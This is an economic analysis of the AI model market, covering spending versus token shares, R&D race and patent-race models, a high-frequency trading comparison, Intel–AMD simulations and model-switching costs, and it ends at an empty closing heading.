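In OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 73 percent of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78 percent two weeks later, up from 31 percent the previous December. Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, still took nearly three quarters of the money. Customers were therefore paying roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

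The other platforms show a similar split. The Vercel figures below are from *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026), and the Ramp spending figure is from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

| Platform and date | Group of models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Closed | 22–27% | nearly 75% |
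| Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic's | 30% | 65% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Open-weight | 36% | 8.6% |
| Ramp, autumn 2026 | Frontier | 45% (September) | 69.5% (October) |

Token use has grown faster than spending because much of the growth is in text that models read, which costs little. An AI agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request, and 99 percent of the agents' tokens were text for the model to read. Much of that text is cached, meaning the seller has stored it from an earlier step and charges less to process it again. A token that a model writes costs 28 times as much as a cached one.

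A company can therefore spend more on frontier models even as their share of the tokens it uses falls sharply. Suppose it buys 10 million tokens from a frontier model at $5 per million and 30 million from a cheap model at $0.20 per million. It pays $50 for the first and $6 for the second. The next year, it doubles its use of the frontier model and has the cheap one, now $0.10 per million, read files all day, which takes 380 million tokens. The frontier model's share of tokens drops from 25 percent to 5 percent, but the company's spending on it doubles to $100, out of a total bill of $138.

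Falling average prices can mislead in the same way, because they don't only reflect customers moving to cheaper models. The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent between early January and late November. OpenRouter attributes 33 percent of that fall to caching, 28 percent to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 16 percent to a higher share of tokens being read rather than written, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Of these causes, only the move to open-weight models looks like possible evidence of overshooting.

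In Zhang and colleagues' model, strong demand for capability can also coexist with a market full of cheap tokens. Suppose one model is one unit less capable than the frontier model and costs a tenth as much. At equal prices, the frontier model would have 15 times the other model's share. If λ is 1.87, which they infer from profit margins, the lower price multiplies the cheap model's share by about 74. The cheap model then handles nearly five times as many tokens, while the frontier model earns about twice as much money. This is not far from what OpenRouter reports, and it can happen without a fall in θ.

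Vercel's data contain a more direct sign that buyers pay for quality, because the pattern also appears among open-weight models. From April to June 2026, these models received less than 4 percent of spending on the gateway. Their share more than doubled in July, almost entirely because of Moonshot and Z.ai, which had just released models built for long agent tasks. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek's. In programming, Anthropic collected more than 80 percent of spending, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens.

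Firms also seem to move towards expensive models as they gain experience. Kharazian's *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026) reports that models charging more than $15 per million output tokens make up 25 percent of a firm's AI spending after its first month and 64 percent by its twenty-first. If ordinary buyers found the best models excessive, one would expect that share to fall. Some of the rise may be because firms that have been buying for that long were early customers, who were probably more technical than later ones.

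### What the spending figures leave open

Spending on closed models is an imperfect measure of demand for capability. Using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Buyers of closed models must be paying for something besides test scores. It could be reliability, familiarity, or ability that the tests don't capture, and only the last would give developers a reason to push capability further.

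Paying a lot for today's best model also doesn't show that buyers would pay more for a better one. Total spending is the closest available guide to that, and it has been weak lately. Among Ramp's customers, AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October, while the average price of a token fell by 21 percent over a month. In November, spending on tokens rose by 0.6 percent. On OpenRouter, spending grew more than eightfold between January and late November, but since early October it hasn't kept pace with the number of tokens.

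Two months of data, one of which includes Thanksgiving, are limited evidence. Spending would also grow slowly if models were becoming more useful and competition passed the gain on to customers through lower prices. Developers would earn a small absolute return either way, but if competition were the cause, buyers would still want better models.

Buyers are also changing what they use AI for. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent, and Kharazian expects cheaper and faster models to suit this kind of work. If AI spreads mainly into similar work, the average buyer will care less about capability, even if programmers care as much as they do now.

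### Buyers who are missing from the data

OpenRouter and Vercel serve software developers who have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to both price and capability. Their data don't cover AI developers' own consumer apps or large companies with negotiated contracts.

Consumer app users probably move to new models at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, while companies that have built and tested their systems around one version probably move more slowly. A consumer app's developer usually makes its new model the default on the day of release, so the old version quickly loses its traffic. Because the developer makes that decision, the speed of the switch doesn't show whether users wanted the new model or would pay more for it.

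Customers who move slowly can still want the best model. In spring 2026 the data vendor YipitData (2026) found that large cloud customers were sending a growing share of their tokens to high-end models. The firm attributes this to customers caring more about reliability, performance and trust in the supplier than about the cost of tokens.

In Ramp's data, which include direct purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic, open-weight models take about 1 percent of AI spending, compared with more than a quarter on OpenRouter. Ramp's figure leaves out models that firms run on their own computers. Ramp's totals also depend on very few buyers. The top 1 percent of firms supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. The median firm in that group spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

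## Why a race can continue when buyers gain little

Firms can keep investing even when buyers won't pay extra for a better model, because a developer that stops improving may lose customers to its rivals.

### Two firms in a market of fixed size

Suppose two firms, A and B, share a market that brings in $10 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and nothing they do can make it larger. Each can spend $1 billion a year to improve its model. If only one does, it takes 65 percent of the market. Otherwise they split it equally. The table shows their yearly profits, with firm A's first.

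| | Firm B stands still | Firm B improves |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stands still | $5bn, $5bn | $3.5bn, $5.5bn |
| Firm A improves | $5.5bn, $3.5bn | $4bn, $4bn |

Firm A earns $0.5 billion more by improving its model, whether or not firm B does the same. Firm B is in the same position, so both improve, and each earns $4 billion instead of the $5 billion it would have earned if neither had improved. The result is the same whether buyers benefit a lot from the improvements or not at all.

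A firm that improves alone wins an extra 15 percent of the market, worth $1.5 billion, so neither firm would invest if improving cost more than that. At a cost of $1 billion, neither would invest if improving alone won less than an extra 10 percent. At Zhang and colleagues' estimate of θ, a lead of less than three months of frontier progress would give the leader 65 percent of a two-firm market. If θ were about a third lower, the same lead would give it only 60 percent.

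The firms end up poorer because the market can't grow. If their improvements together brought in another $2 billion of business, each would be back at $5 billion.

The two firms could also agree not to build better models. A firm that broke the agreement would earn an extra $0.5 billion a year until its rival caught up. After that, it would earn $1 billion a year less than under the agreement, so it would lose money overall if the rival responded quickly. But developers can keep a training run secret for months, a third firm could take customers from both, and the agreement might well break competition law.

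### Why equal rivals don't both stop

In the table a firm either improves or doesn't, but in practice it can also improve a little. *The Power Game* studies two laboratories that each choose how far to advance. A leading laboratory earns part of its money from one-time rewards for solving a problem first, and the rest from selling the same service repeatedly. In repeated sales, price competition leaves two equal laboratories with no profit, while a leader can charge for its extra quality.

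When the laboratories are level, even a small lead earns something, and the gain is proportional to the lead. The computing power it takes rises with the square of the lead. For a small lead x, the net gain is about

ωa(1 − ¾f)x − ½rx²,

where ω is the size of the prize, a says how fast a task's value grows with its length, f is the fraction of the prize that goes only to the first to solve a problem, and r is the price of computing power.

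Suppose a lead of x units earns $2 billion × x and costs $4 billion × x². A lead of one unit would cost twice what it earned, but a lead of a tenth of a unit would earn $200 million and cost only $40 million. Because the cost shrinks faster than the earnings as the lead gets smaller, a small enough lead is profitable however small the prize. If both laboratories stood still, either could therefore gain by taking a small lead, so standing still is not an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither could gain by changing course alone.

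Satisfied households don't weaken this incentive, because their demand doesn't affect the prize. In *The Power Game*, it affects only the price of computing power, which households and laboratories compete for. That price doubles if training uses half of all computing power and rises tenfold if training uses nine tenths. Much of the money in a fierce race then goes to chip owners.

The result is limited because it doesn't establish how much the laboratories will spend. In the example, the most profitable lead is a quarter of a unit and costs $250 million. If the prize shrank to 1 percent of its original size, the most profitable lead would cost only $25,000. The race would then be over for practical purposes, although it would continue in the mathematical sense.

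Even given this result, a laboratory that expects its rival to pull ahead may prefer to save its money rather than race, because a laggard earns nothing from repeat sales whether it is slightly or far behind.

### When each step has a minimum cost

The argument also requires that a laboratory can take a step as small as it likes. Suppose instead that every training run in the example has a fixed cost, however small the improvement. When the laboratories are level, the most profitable step gains $250 million before that cost. If the fixed cost is higher than that, no step is worth taking, and both laboratories can stay where they are.

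This limit depends on the square of the prize, so halving the prize lowers it to $62.5 million. A fixed cost that was too small to stop the race when buyers paid well could therefore stop it when they pay less.

*The Power Game* shows that both laboratories may stop advancing if the smallest possible step is too large, but it treats this as a side effect of simplifying the calculation. For AI it is probably a real possibility, since a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can make the smallest step cheaper by releasing several versions based on one large run.

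A fixed cost may also delay the next step rather than prevent it. Zhang and colleagues simulate two equal developers while the research frontier advances at about its recent pace. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or keeps its current model. The longer a developer waits, the bigger the improvement it can release, and eventually the improvement is worth the cost. The table compares competing developers with a cartel, in which the two maximise their joint profit.

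| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per firm per year, competing | Releases per firm per year, cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The competing developers release more often because they are taking customers from each other. This competition raises the number of releases by a third to a half when releases are cheap, but by only about 10 to 15 percent when they are expensive. Even the cartel keeps releasing, because customers can leave for open-weight models, which keep improving. At costs between 1 and 3 percent the simulation doesn't settle, because each developer's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's.

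The simulation assumes that the research frontier keeps advancing, so it covers when developers release models, not whether they keep doing research. If research also stopped, waiting would not make the next release a bigger improvement, and a high enough fixed cost could end the race.

### Close rivals and laggards

So far the firms have started level. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, consider what happens when one is ahead. In their step-by-step innovation model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. The leader earns the most, the laggard earns nothing, and level firms earn an amount in between that falls as they compete more fiercely.

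Fierce competition leads firms that are level with their rivals to innovate more, because pulling ahead lets them escape a market in which they earn little. It also makes laggards innovate less, since catching up would only put them in that same market.

Suppose innovating at a rate of n steps a year costs n²/2, and a laggard also catches up by copying at a rate h. With an interest rate r, a level firm's innovation rate n and a laggard's m satisfy

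n²/2 + (r + h)n = leader's profit − level firm's profit,

m²/2 + (r + h + n)m = level firm's profit + n²/2.

The table shows the solutions to these equations for a leader's profit of 1, an interest rate of 3 percent and a copying rate of 0.42. The laggard's rate includes copying.

| Profit of each level firm | Level firm's steps per year | Laggard's steps per year | Share of time the firms are level | Total steps per year |
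|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak competition) | 0.65 | 0.94 | 42% | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 33% | 1.12 |
| 0 (fierce competition) | 1.03 | 0.74 | 26% | 1.10 |

As competition increases, firms that are level try harder to pull ahead, so they spend less time level and more time as a leader and a discouraged laggard. Total innovation therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U. In this example the rise and fall are small, and competition mostly changes which firms innovate.

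Aghion and colleagues found strong evidence of an inverted U between competition and innovation in data on firms over time. In an earlier version of the paper, published in 2002, they used the American patents of British firms. They predicted a steeper inverted U in industries where firms are closer together in technology, and the data fitted this as well.

The leading AI developers are close together. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median frontier version from Anthropic arrived one week after a rival's. If such firms count as level, the step-by-step model predicts that a price war between them would make them invest more in capability, because they would earn less by staying level. It also predicts that developers further behind would invest less.

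Zhang and colleagues reach a similar prediction from their own estimates. They start with three equal developers, each with 27 percent of the market. A developer that moves 0.3 units of capability ahead, or about three and a half months of frontier progress, gains 19 points and reaches 46 percent. One that falls 0.3 units behind loses 13 points and drops to 14 percent. In a related calculation, a developer 0.3 units behind invests almost nothing, while one 0.3 units ahead invests enough to keep pace with the frontier.

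AI laggards have not behaved this way. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 units to 0.39, or from about nine months of progress to four and a half. Copying may have made it cheap to catch up, or open-weight developers may want something besides revenue from today's models. They can also earn money by selling a weaker model at a low price, which a theory that gives laggards no profit leaves out. The prediction about close rivals seems more useful for AI than the one about laggards.

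### High-frequency trading

Stock trading shows how long a race can last when the competitors' progress does almost nothing for customers. A futures contract on the S&P 500 index trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the price of one moves, the other follows a moment later. A trader who acts before the second price moves makes a nearly riskless profit, so trading firms compete to be the fastest.

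In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim measured these price gaps. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from winning the race to each one stayed constant, as the Richmond Fed notes in a summary of the study.

The prize for being first lasts because it comes from price movements, which happen however fast the traders are. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so someone always comes first, even if every firm has the same equipment. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news. One has an offer at the old price and tries to withdraw it while the other nine try to accept it, so nine times out of ten it fails to withdraw the offer in time.

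Firms that offer to trade protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for it. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) presents a theory in which firms keep joining the race until their total spending on speed equals the prize. One company spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and faster links soon made it obsolete.

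Budish and colleagues put the value of this single trade at about $75 million a year. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, then measured speed races across the London Stock Exchange. They used nine weeks of messages from 2015, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. Shares in the average large company had about one race a minute. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2.

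Aquilina and colleagues estimate that those small sums add up to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, and that ending speed races would make trading 17 percent cheaper for investors. Budish puts the total at tens of billions of dollars a year when other markets, such as bonds and currencies, are included.

AI buyers reward small leads much less reliably than a stock exchange does. On an exchange, a firm that is a few millionths of a second ahead can win the whole prize, and in London the firm that was ahead lost only about 4 percent of the time. A company choosing an AI model may not notice a small difference in capability, or may not think it worth switching for. The prize for a slight lead in AI is therefore smaller and less certain, so a fixed cost can more easily stop the race.

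Budish and colleagues propose a remedy that would make small leads in trading almost worthless too. Exchanges would collect orders and process them in batches, for example every tenth of a second. A firm that was 5 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second before a batch closed, a one-in-20,000 chance. Prices would still move as much as before, but firms would have to compete by offering better prices.

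### Whether the race is wasteful

Investors get almost nothing from the speed race, whereas better AI models can help the people who buy them. A developer deciding how much to invest ignores the profit its rivals lose, which pushes it to spend too much. It also ignores any benefit that buyers get without paying for it, which pushes it to spend too little.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing is about 0.74 times this uncaptured benefit. Suppose an improvement would raise a developer's profit by $150 million. On their figures, rivals would lose $74 million and buyers would gain $100 million beyond what they paid. The total gain would be $176 million, 17 percent more than the developer's gain. Developers would therefore invest too little, turning down some improvements that were worth making.

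With the prices that their model predicts, the ratio depends only on market shares:

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s).

Here s is the developer's own share, 27 percent, and s₀ is the 19 percent held by alternatives assumed to earn no profit, such as open-weight models sold at cost. When a customer leaves one of these for a better model, the customer gains and no rival loses profit, which keeps the ratio below 1. As open-weight models catch up with the frontier and win more customers, the ratio falls further, to 0.51 in one of the study's calculations.

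The simulated developers also release models less often than would be best for firms and buyers together. When a release costs 0.6 percent of annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year, while the best rate is between six and twelve. When it costs 4 percent, each releases 1.5 times a year, while the best rate is three or four.

Other estimates of profit margins and price sensitivity give ratios from 0.15 to 0.89, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The conclusion could reverse if buyers were more price-sensitive than the study estimates and developers still kept their margins high. At a margin of 80 percent, for example, price sensitivity would have to exceed 2.3, while the study's highest estimate is about 2.

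A more serious problem is that the calculation uses buyers' choices between models to infer how much they gain. If buyers pick the model with the best test scores but get little more done with it, the true benefit is smaller than estimated and the true ratio is higher. In the two-firm example, all spending on improvements is wasted if buyers gain nothing from them. The estimate therefore can't show that a race would still be worthwhile once buyers had all the capability they could use.

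Zhang and colleagues count only developers' profits, buyers' benefits and the cost of computing power. They leave out harms to people who neither sell nor buy the models, including victims of accidents or misuse and workers who lose their jobs. They also leave out benefits to these people, such as cheaper products from companies that use AI or research findings they can build on.

In the example, the total gain exceeded the developer's own by $26 million. If the improvement caused more than $26 million of net harm to outsiders, about 17 cents per dollar of the developer's gain, the developer would have too much reason to invest rather than too little. The race can also add to that harm, for instance if a developer cuts safety testing short to release its model before a rival.

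## How market share and lock-in change the incentive to invest

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a 1 percent improvement raises a firm's profit by 1 + θ(1 − s) percent, where s is the firm's market share. This percentage shrinks as the firm's share grows, but a larger firm can still gain more in dollars because it starts with a larger profit.

The table shows the gain when all firms together earn $10 billion a year and θ is 3. The last column leaves out the 1 to show the gain if buyers no longer paid for the improvement itself but still chose the better of two equally priced models.

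| Firm's market share | Gain when buyers pay for improvement | Gain when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 million | $27 million |
| 30% | $93 million | $63 million |
| 50% | $125 million | $75 million |
| 70% | $133 million | $63 million |
| 90% | $117 million | $27 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $0 |

On these figures, a dominant firm's motive to invest weakens much more when buyers are satisfied than the motive of either of two evenly matched rivals, and a monopolist's disappears. But this calculation leaves out any improvement in rivals' models, and a dominant firm may invest because it expects a rival to improve.

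### What a monopolist stands to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive market, each considering a patentable invention that would cut costs. Suppose customers buy 100 − p million units of a service a year at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to supply. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging $80, which brings in $400 million a year after costs. If the invention cuts the unit cost to $40, the monopolist can charge $70 and make $900 million, a gain of $500 million.

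If many firms sell the service instead, competition holds the price at $60 and none of them makes a profit. A firm that patents the invention can charge just under $60, sell 40 million units and earn $800 million, all of it new. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had, which economists call the replacement effect.

Arrow assumed that nobody could challenge the monopolist. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. If an entrant patents the invention, it can undercut the monopolist and earn $800 million, leaving the monopolist with nothing. If the monopolist gets the patent, it earns $900 million, so it will outbid the entrant. The monopolist has more at stake because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. Investing early to keep a rival out is called preemption.

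Gilbert later explained that the result needs strong assumptions. The firm that spends the most must be almost certain to win the patent, and the patent must close off the only way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that firms must be unable to sell the patent afterwards. If they can sell it, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race.

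An AI developer that finishes a better model doesn't stop its rivals from building one too. But it could still preempt them by serving customers first, if those customers stay.

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that the entrant can regain its advantage when research may fail. In her model the monopolist invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. A simpler one-year contest shows why. Suppose each firm succeeds with probability p, and a coin toss decides who gets the patent if both do. If the entrant fails, success gains the monopolist $500 million, as in Arrow's case. If the entrant succeeds, the monopolist's own success gives it an even chance of $900 million instead of nothing. In millions of dollars, success is therefore worth

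500(1 − p) + 450p to the monopolist, and

800(1 − p) + 400p to the entrant.

If p is 10 percent, success is worth $495 million to the monopolist and $760 million to the entrant. The monopolist has the stronger motive only if p is above about 86 percent.

When the invention is smaller, the monopolist has the stronger motive to invest even at lower values of p. If the invention cut the cost only from $60 to $55, this would be true whenever p was above 38 percent, because an entrant with such a small cost advantage would earn little. Gilbert reports that it is easy to find plausible examples of this kind in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the entrant. Under this theory, we should therefore expect dominant firms to make small improvements and challengers to make large ones.

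The replacement effect is also weaker when the old product keeps selling. Gilbert cites a model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than an entrant would, because the monopolist can sell the old and new versions to different customers. AI developers do something similar when they keep selling cheaper models alongside their best one.

### How a lead can end a race

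*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm that is behind gives up. In its simplest case, two firms pursue one patent, and each firm's chance of success grows with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is worth enough for one firm to complete the research profitably, but not for two. The firm that started first, even by a day, will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out at once.

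A follower may drop out even though it could still have won by luck. The hope of leapfrogging the leader and becoming the favourite keeps a follower in the race. If the research has two stages, a follower that happens to finish the first stage early moves ahead, and the former leader may then drop out. Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race, because the follower can catch up before the leader notices.

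Fudenberg and colleagues use the case with secrecy to show how the leader invests. In each period a firm can stay idle, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's progress one period late. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, one step costs $4 million, and two steps cost $12 million. The table shows the firms' best choices when the leader has four steps left.

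| How far behind the follower is | Follower's choice | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps |
| One step | Drops out 93% of the time, otherwise takes two steps | Two steps 54% of the time, otherwise one |
| Two steps or more | Drops out | One step |

A firm that is level with its rival spends $24 million and finishes in two periods. A leader with no rival left keeps investing, but it spends $16 million and takes four periods to finish because it no longer has a reason to pay for speed.

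A smaller prize also makes level firms less willing to race at full speed. They always race at full speed within eight steps of the end when the prize is $100 million, but only within four steps when it is $50 million.

AI followers have more reason to continue, because they can still sell a weaker model and try again in the next round. Leaders may also cut their spending before their rivals give up. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader spends less and relies on the knowledge it has built up, while the follower spends more to catch up.

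*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result for two AI developers. In its model, further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and each firm chooses when to stop. The two firms always take the technology at least as far as one would if its rival stayed at the starting point. This follows from the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. The term θ(1 − s) has that property because a stronger rival lowers s. But the firms in this model advance at a fixed speed and pay nothing for it, so a follower never has to decide whether catching up is worth the money.

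### Lock-in early and late

Lock-in makes a customer more valuable to win and harder to take from a rival. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes how sellers offer bargains to attract new customers, then charge them more once leaving would be costly. In the simplest case, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later high prices. But according to *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005), lock-in raises profits in most models, because firms concentrate on their own customers and compete less for their rivals'.

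Both works are mainly about prices, but their reasoning also applies to capability. Suppose ten million customers each pay $100 a year, and a developer that leads for one year attracts an extra 15 percent of the customers choosing a supplier that year. Without lock-in, all ten million choose every year, so the lead brings in 1.5 million customers for a year, worth $150 million. If all ten million are signing five-year contracts that year, the same lead is worth $750 million. A lead in any of the next four years is then worth almost nothing, because hardly anyone is choosing.

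This pattern depends on customers choosing at the same time. If a fifth of the contracts expired each year, a one-year lead would win 300,000 customers worth $500 each, or $150 million, the same as without lock-in. The race would slow after the first rush, but only to the pace it would have had without lock-in. It would slow further if customers still found it hard or expensive to switch when their contracts ended.

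A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price has to balance earning more from existing customers against attracting new ones. The more customers it already has, the more it favors a high price. Klemperer calls this the fat-cat effect, and it tends to make large market shares shrink and small ones grow. This helps an entrant that needs only new customers, but one that must take many existing customers to reach a viable size still has to overcome their switching costs. A firm with a large locked-in base would presumably also have less reason to pay for a better model, unless its customers had started to leave.

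Customers may also stay with a product because other people use it, as with a computer operating system, which economists call a network effect. Klemperer warns that if everyone believes a firm such as Microsoft could offer the highest quality, the firm may never do so, because customers expect it to win back any business it loses and choose it anyway. This is less of a problem for AI models as long as a user gains little from other people choosing the same model.

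### Why rising spending keeps the number of firms small

If every firm in an industry needs a factory of a certain size, a larger market usually has room for more firms. Sutton (1991), in *Sunk costs and market structure*, distinguished the cost of such a factory from costs whose size firms choose, which economists call endogenous sunk costs. If spending more wins customers, firms respond to a larger market by spending more, and the number of firms stays small. Sutton's main example was advertising in the European food industry, and a later book extended the idea to technology, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000).

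A contest simpler than Sutton's models shows how this can happen. Suppose firms divide a market in proportion to their spending raised to the power γ. If γ is 1.5, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets about 2.8 times its share. With n equal firms, each does best by spending a fraction

γ(n − 1)/n²

of what the whole market earns before this spending, and it takes in a fraction 1/n. With three firms, both fractions are one third, so each firm breaks even. If there were four, all of them would lose money.

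The size of the market doesn't appear in the formula. If the market grows from $12 billion to $24 billion, each of the three firms raises its spending from $4 billion to $8 billion, and there is still no room for a fourth. A race can therefore be very expensive even with few firms.

The limit disappears if γ is 1 or less, and a growing market can then support more firms. For AI developers, γ depends on how much capability their money buys, how strongly customers respond to that capability, and how many kinds of customer one model can attract. If a general model is good at programming, law and translation, its developer can spread the cost over all three. Specialists would have more room if each field needed a separate model.

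If buyers become less interested in capability, γ falls. At γ = 1, each of the three firms would spend 22 percent of what the market earns instead of 33 percent, which could leave room for other firms. But a downturn can also reduce the number of firms. Wheeler warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026).

### Intel with and without AMD

Theory alone doesn't settle whether a dominant firm invests more with a rival or without one. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the question in personal computer processors. Their data run from 1993 to 2004, around when the industry's race for higher clock speeds ended. Intel and AMD made about 95 percent of these processors, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. The data include prices, production costs, market shares, research spending and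 surveys of the processors people already owned.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. More research raises the chance of a 20 percent improvement in the firm's processor, and a firm that is behind can improve for less money because it learns from the leader. Customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better. Goettler and Gordon chose seven parameters, including how much buyers value quality, to make the simulated industry resemble the real one on 15 measures, and then changed which firms were competing.

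| Simulated industry | Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $297 | $1,672 million |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | 50.1% | $147 | $652 million |
| Prices and research set to benefit firms and buyers together | 86.9% | $44 | $6,672 million |

Without AMD, innovation would have been 4.2 percent faster, but prices would have been about 50 percent higher and consumers about $12 billion a year worse off. Two firms as strong as Intel would have innovated more slowly than Intel and AMD did, because fierce price competition would have left them less to gain from research.

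Intel never operated without AMD during the period, so these results depend on the model. The model allows each firm only one product, and a standard statistical test rejects it. Goettler and Gordon say their estimates of buyers' preferences are far from the values at which competition would speed up innovation. Other assumptions could still change a difference as small as 4.2 percent, so the finding about prices seems more reliable.

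Their simulations also support the idea that a leader innovates less when its follower is too far behind to catch up. When equally strong firms couldn't learn from each other, a firm that fell seven steps behind stopped investing, and the leader then innovated less. Innovation was fastest when followers' ability to learn from the leader was about 40 percent of its estimated real level. At that level, two equal firms innovated 11 percent faster than a monopolist.

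In most of the simulations, innovation also responded more strongly to buyers' preferences with two firms than with one. If buyers came to care less about quality, competing chipmakers would slow down more than a monopolist. The first table suggests the opposite for AI. The difference is probably because processors last for years.

### Whether AI developers compete with their own past models

A processor keeps working for years, so most customers already own one. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements. Even a chipmaker with no rivals earns nothing more from these customers until its new processor is good enough for them to replace their old one. In the simulation, the average upgrade was a 410 percent improvement when Intel was alone and a 261 percent improvement when it competed with AMD.

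AI customers pay for continued access rather than making a one-time purchase. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays $720 over three years even if the model never improves, whereas someone satisfied with a $297 processor pays once. A company that pays by the token also keeps paying for as long as it uses last year's model. An AI monopolist wouldn't have to outdo its own past models to keep that income, so the finding that Intel would innovate faster without a competitor probably doesn't apply to AI. The pattern in the first table, where satisfied buyers weaken a dominant firm's motive most, is more plausible for AI.

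Goettler and Gordon's other simulations only partly support this. When more first-time buyers arrive, old processors matter less, and a monopolist innovates less while two rivals innovate more. This case seems to fit AI, which is growing fast. But when processors wear out faster, innovation falls more with two firms than with one, because buyers get less use from each purchase and so gain less from choosing the better product. That should matter less for a subscriber, who can keep using the better model by renewing.

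Open-weight models are an exception because, like processors, they can be used indefinitely by anyone who has one, and the developer can't take them back. Even a company with a monopoly on closed models would have to stay ahead of the best open-weight model already published. But if nobody published a better one, the company could stop improving its own models and still keep its lead.

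## How firmly AI customers are held, and how fast rivals catch up

A leading AI developer could slow down if its customers would stay with a slightly worse model, or if rivals would need years to build a better one. Changing the model inside a working product takes companies a lot of work, yet much of the market moves to new models within weeks.

### What it takes to change models

In October 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that 47 percent said their company had, in the past year, replaced the model in a system already in use while keeping the software around it. Of those, 70 percent said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent said it took more than a month. Only 13 percent found it almost effortless.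 In 45 percent of cases, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

These percentages are rough. VentureBeat's respondents choose to take part, and its June survey on the same subject had only 101 of them, according to *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. If October's survey was about that size, the 70 percent is based on fewer than 50 people's answers and could be off by 13 points through chance alone. VentureBeat also didn't ask why companies swapped models. Respondents could answer yes whether their company had moved to a rival's model or to its existing supplier's next one.

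Switching models takes work because engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit one model's behavior. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that "a new model just maybe acts differently" inside software built for the old one. Some companies also fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples, and that training doesn't carry over to a replacement. PayPal now does less fine-tuning, partly for this reason.

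Most of this work is also necessary when a company upgrades to its present supplier's next model, so it ties the customer to a version more than to a developer, and not for long. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish when they will stop serving each model. Zhang and colleagues put the median service life at 16 months across 141 releases. When a developer withdraws a model that isn't open-weight, even a satisfied customer must redo the work, and a rival can compete for its business then.

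When customers choose a new model, their current supplier probably has some advantage, because its new model may behave more like the one they already use. The evidence for this is weak. Zhang and colleagues found that, within individual applications, a new version took somewhat more business from its own developer's older versions than from rivals' models, but the difference could be due to chance.

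### How fast the market moves

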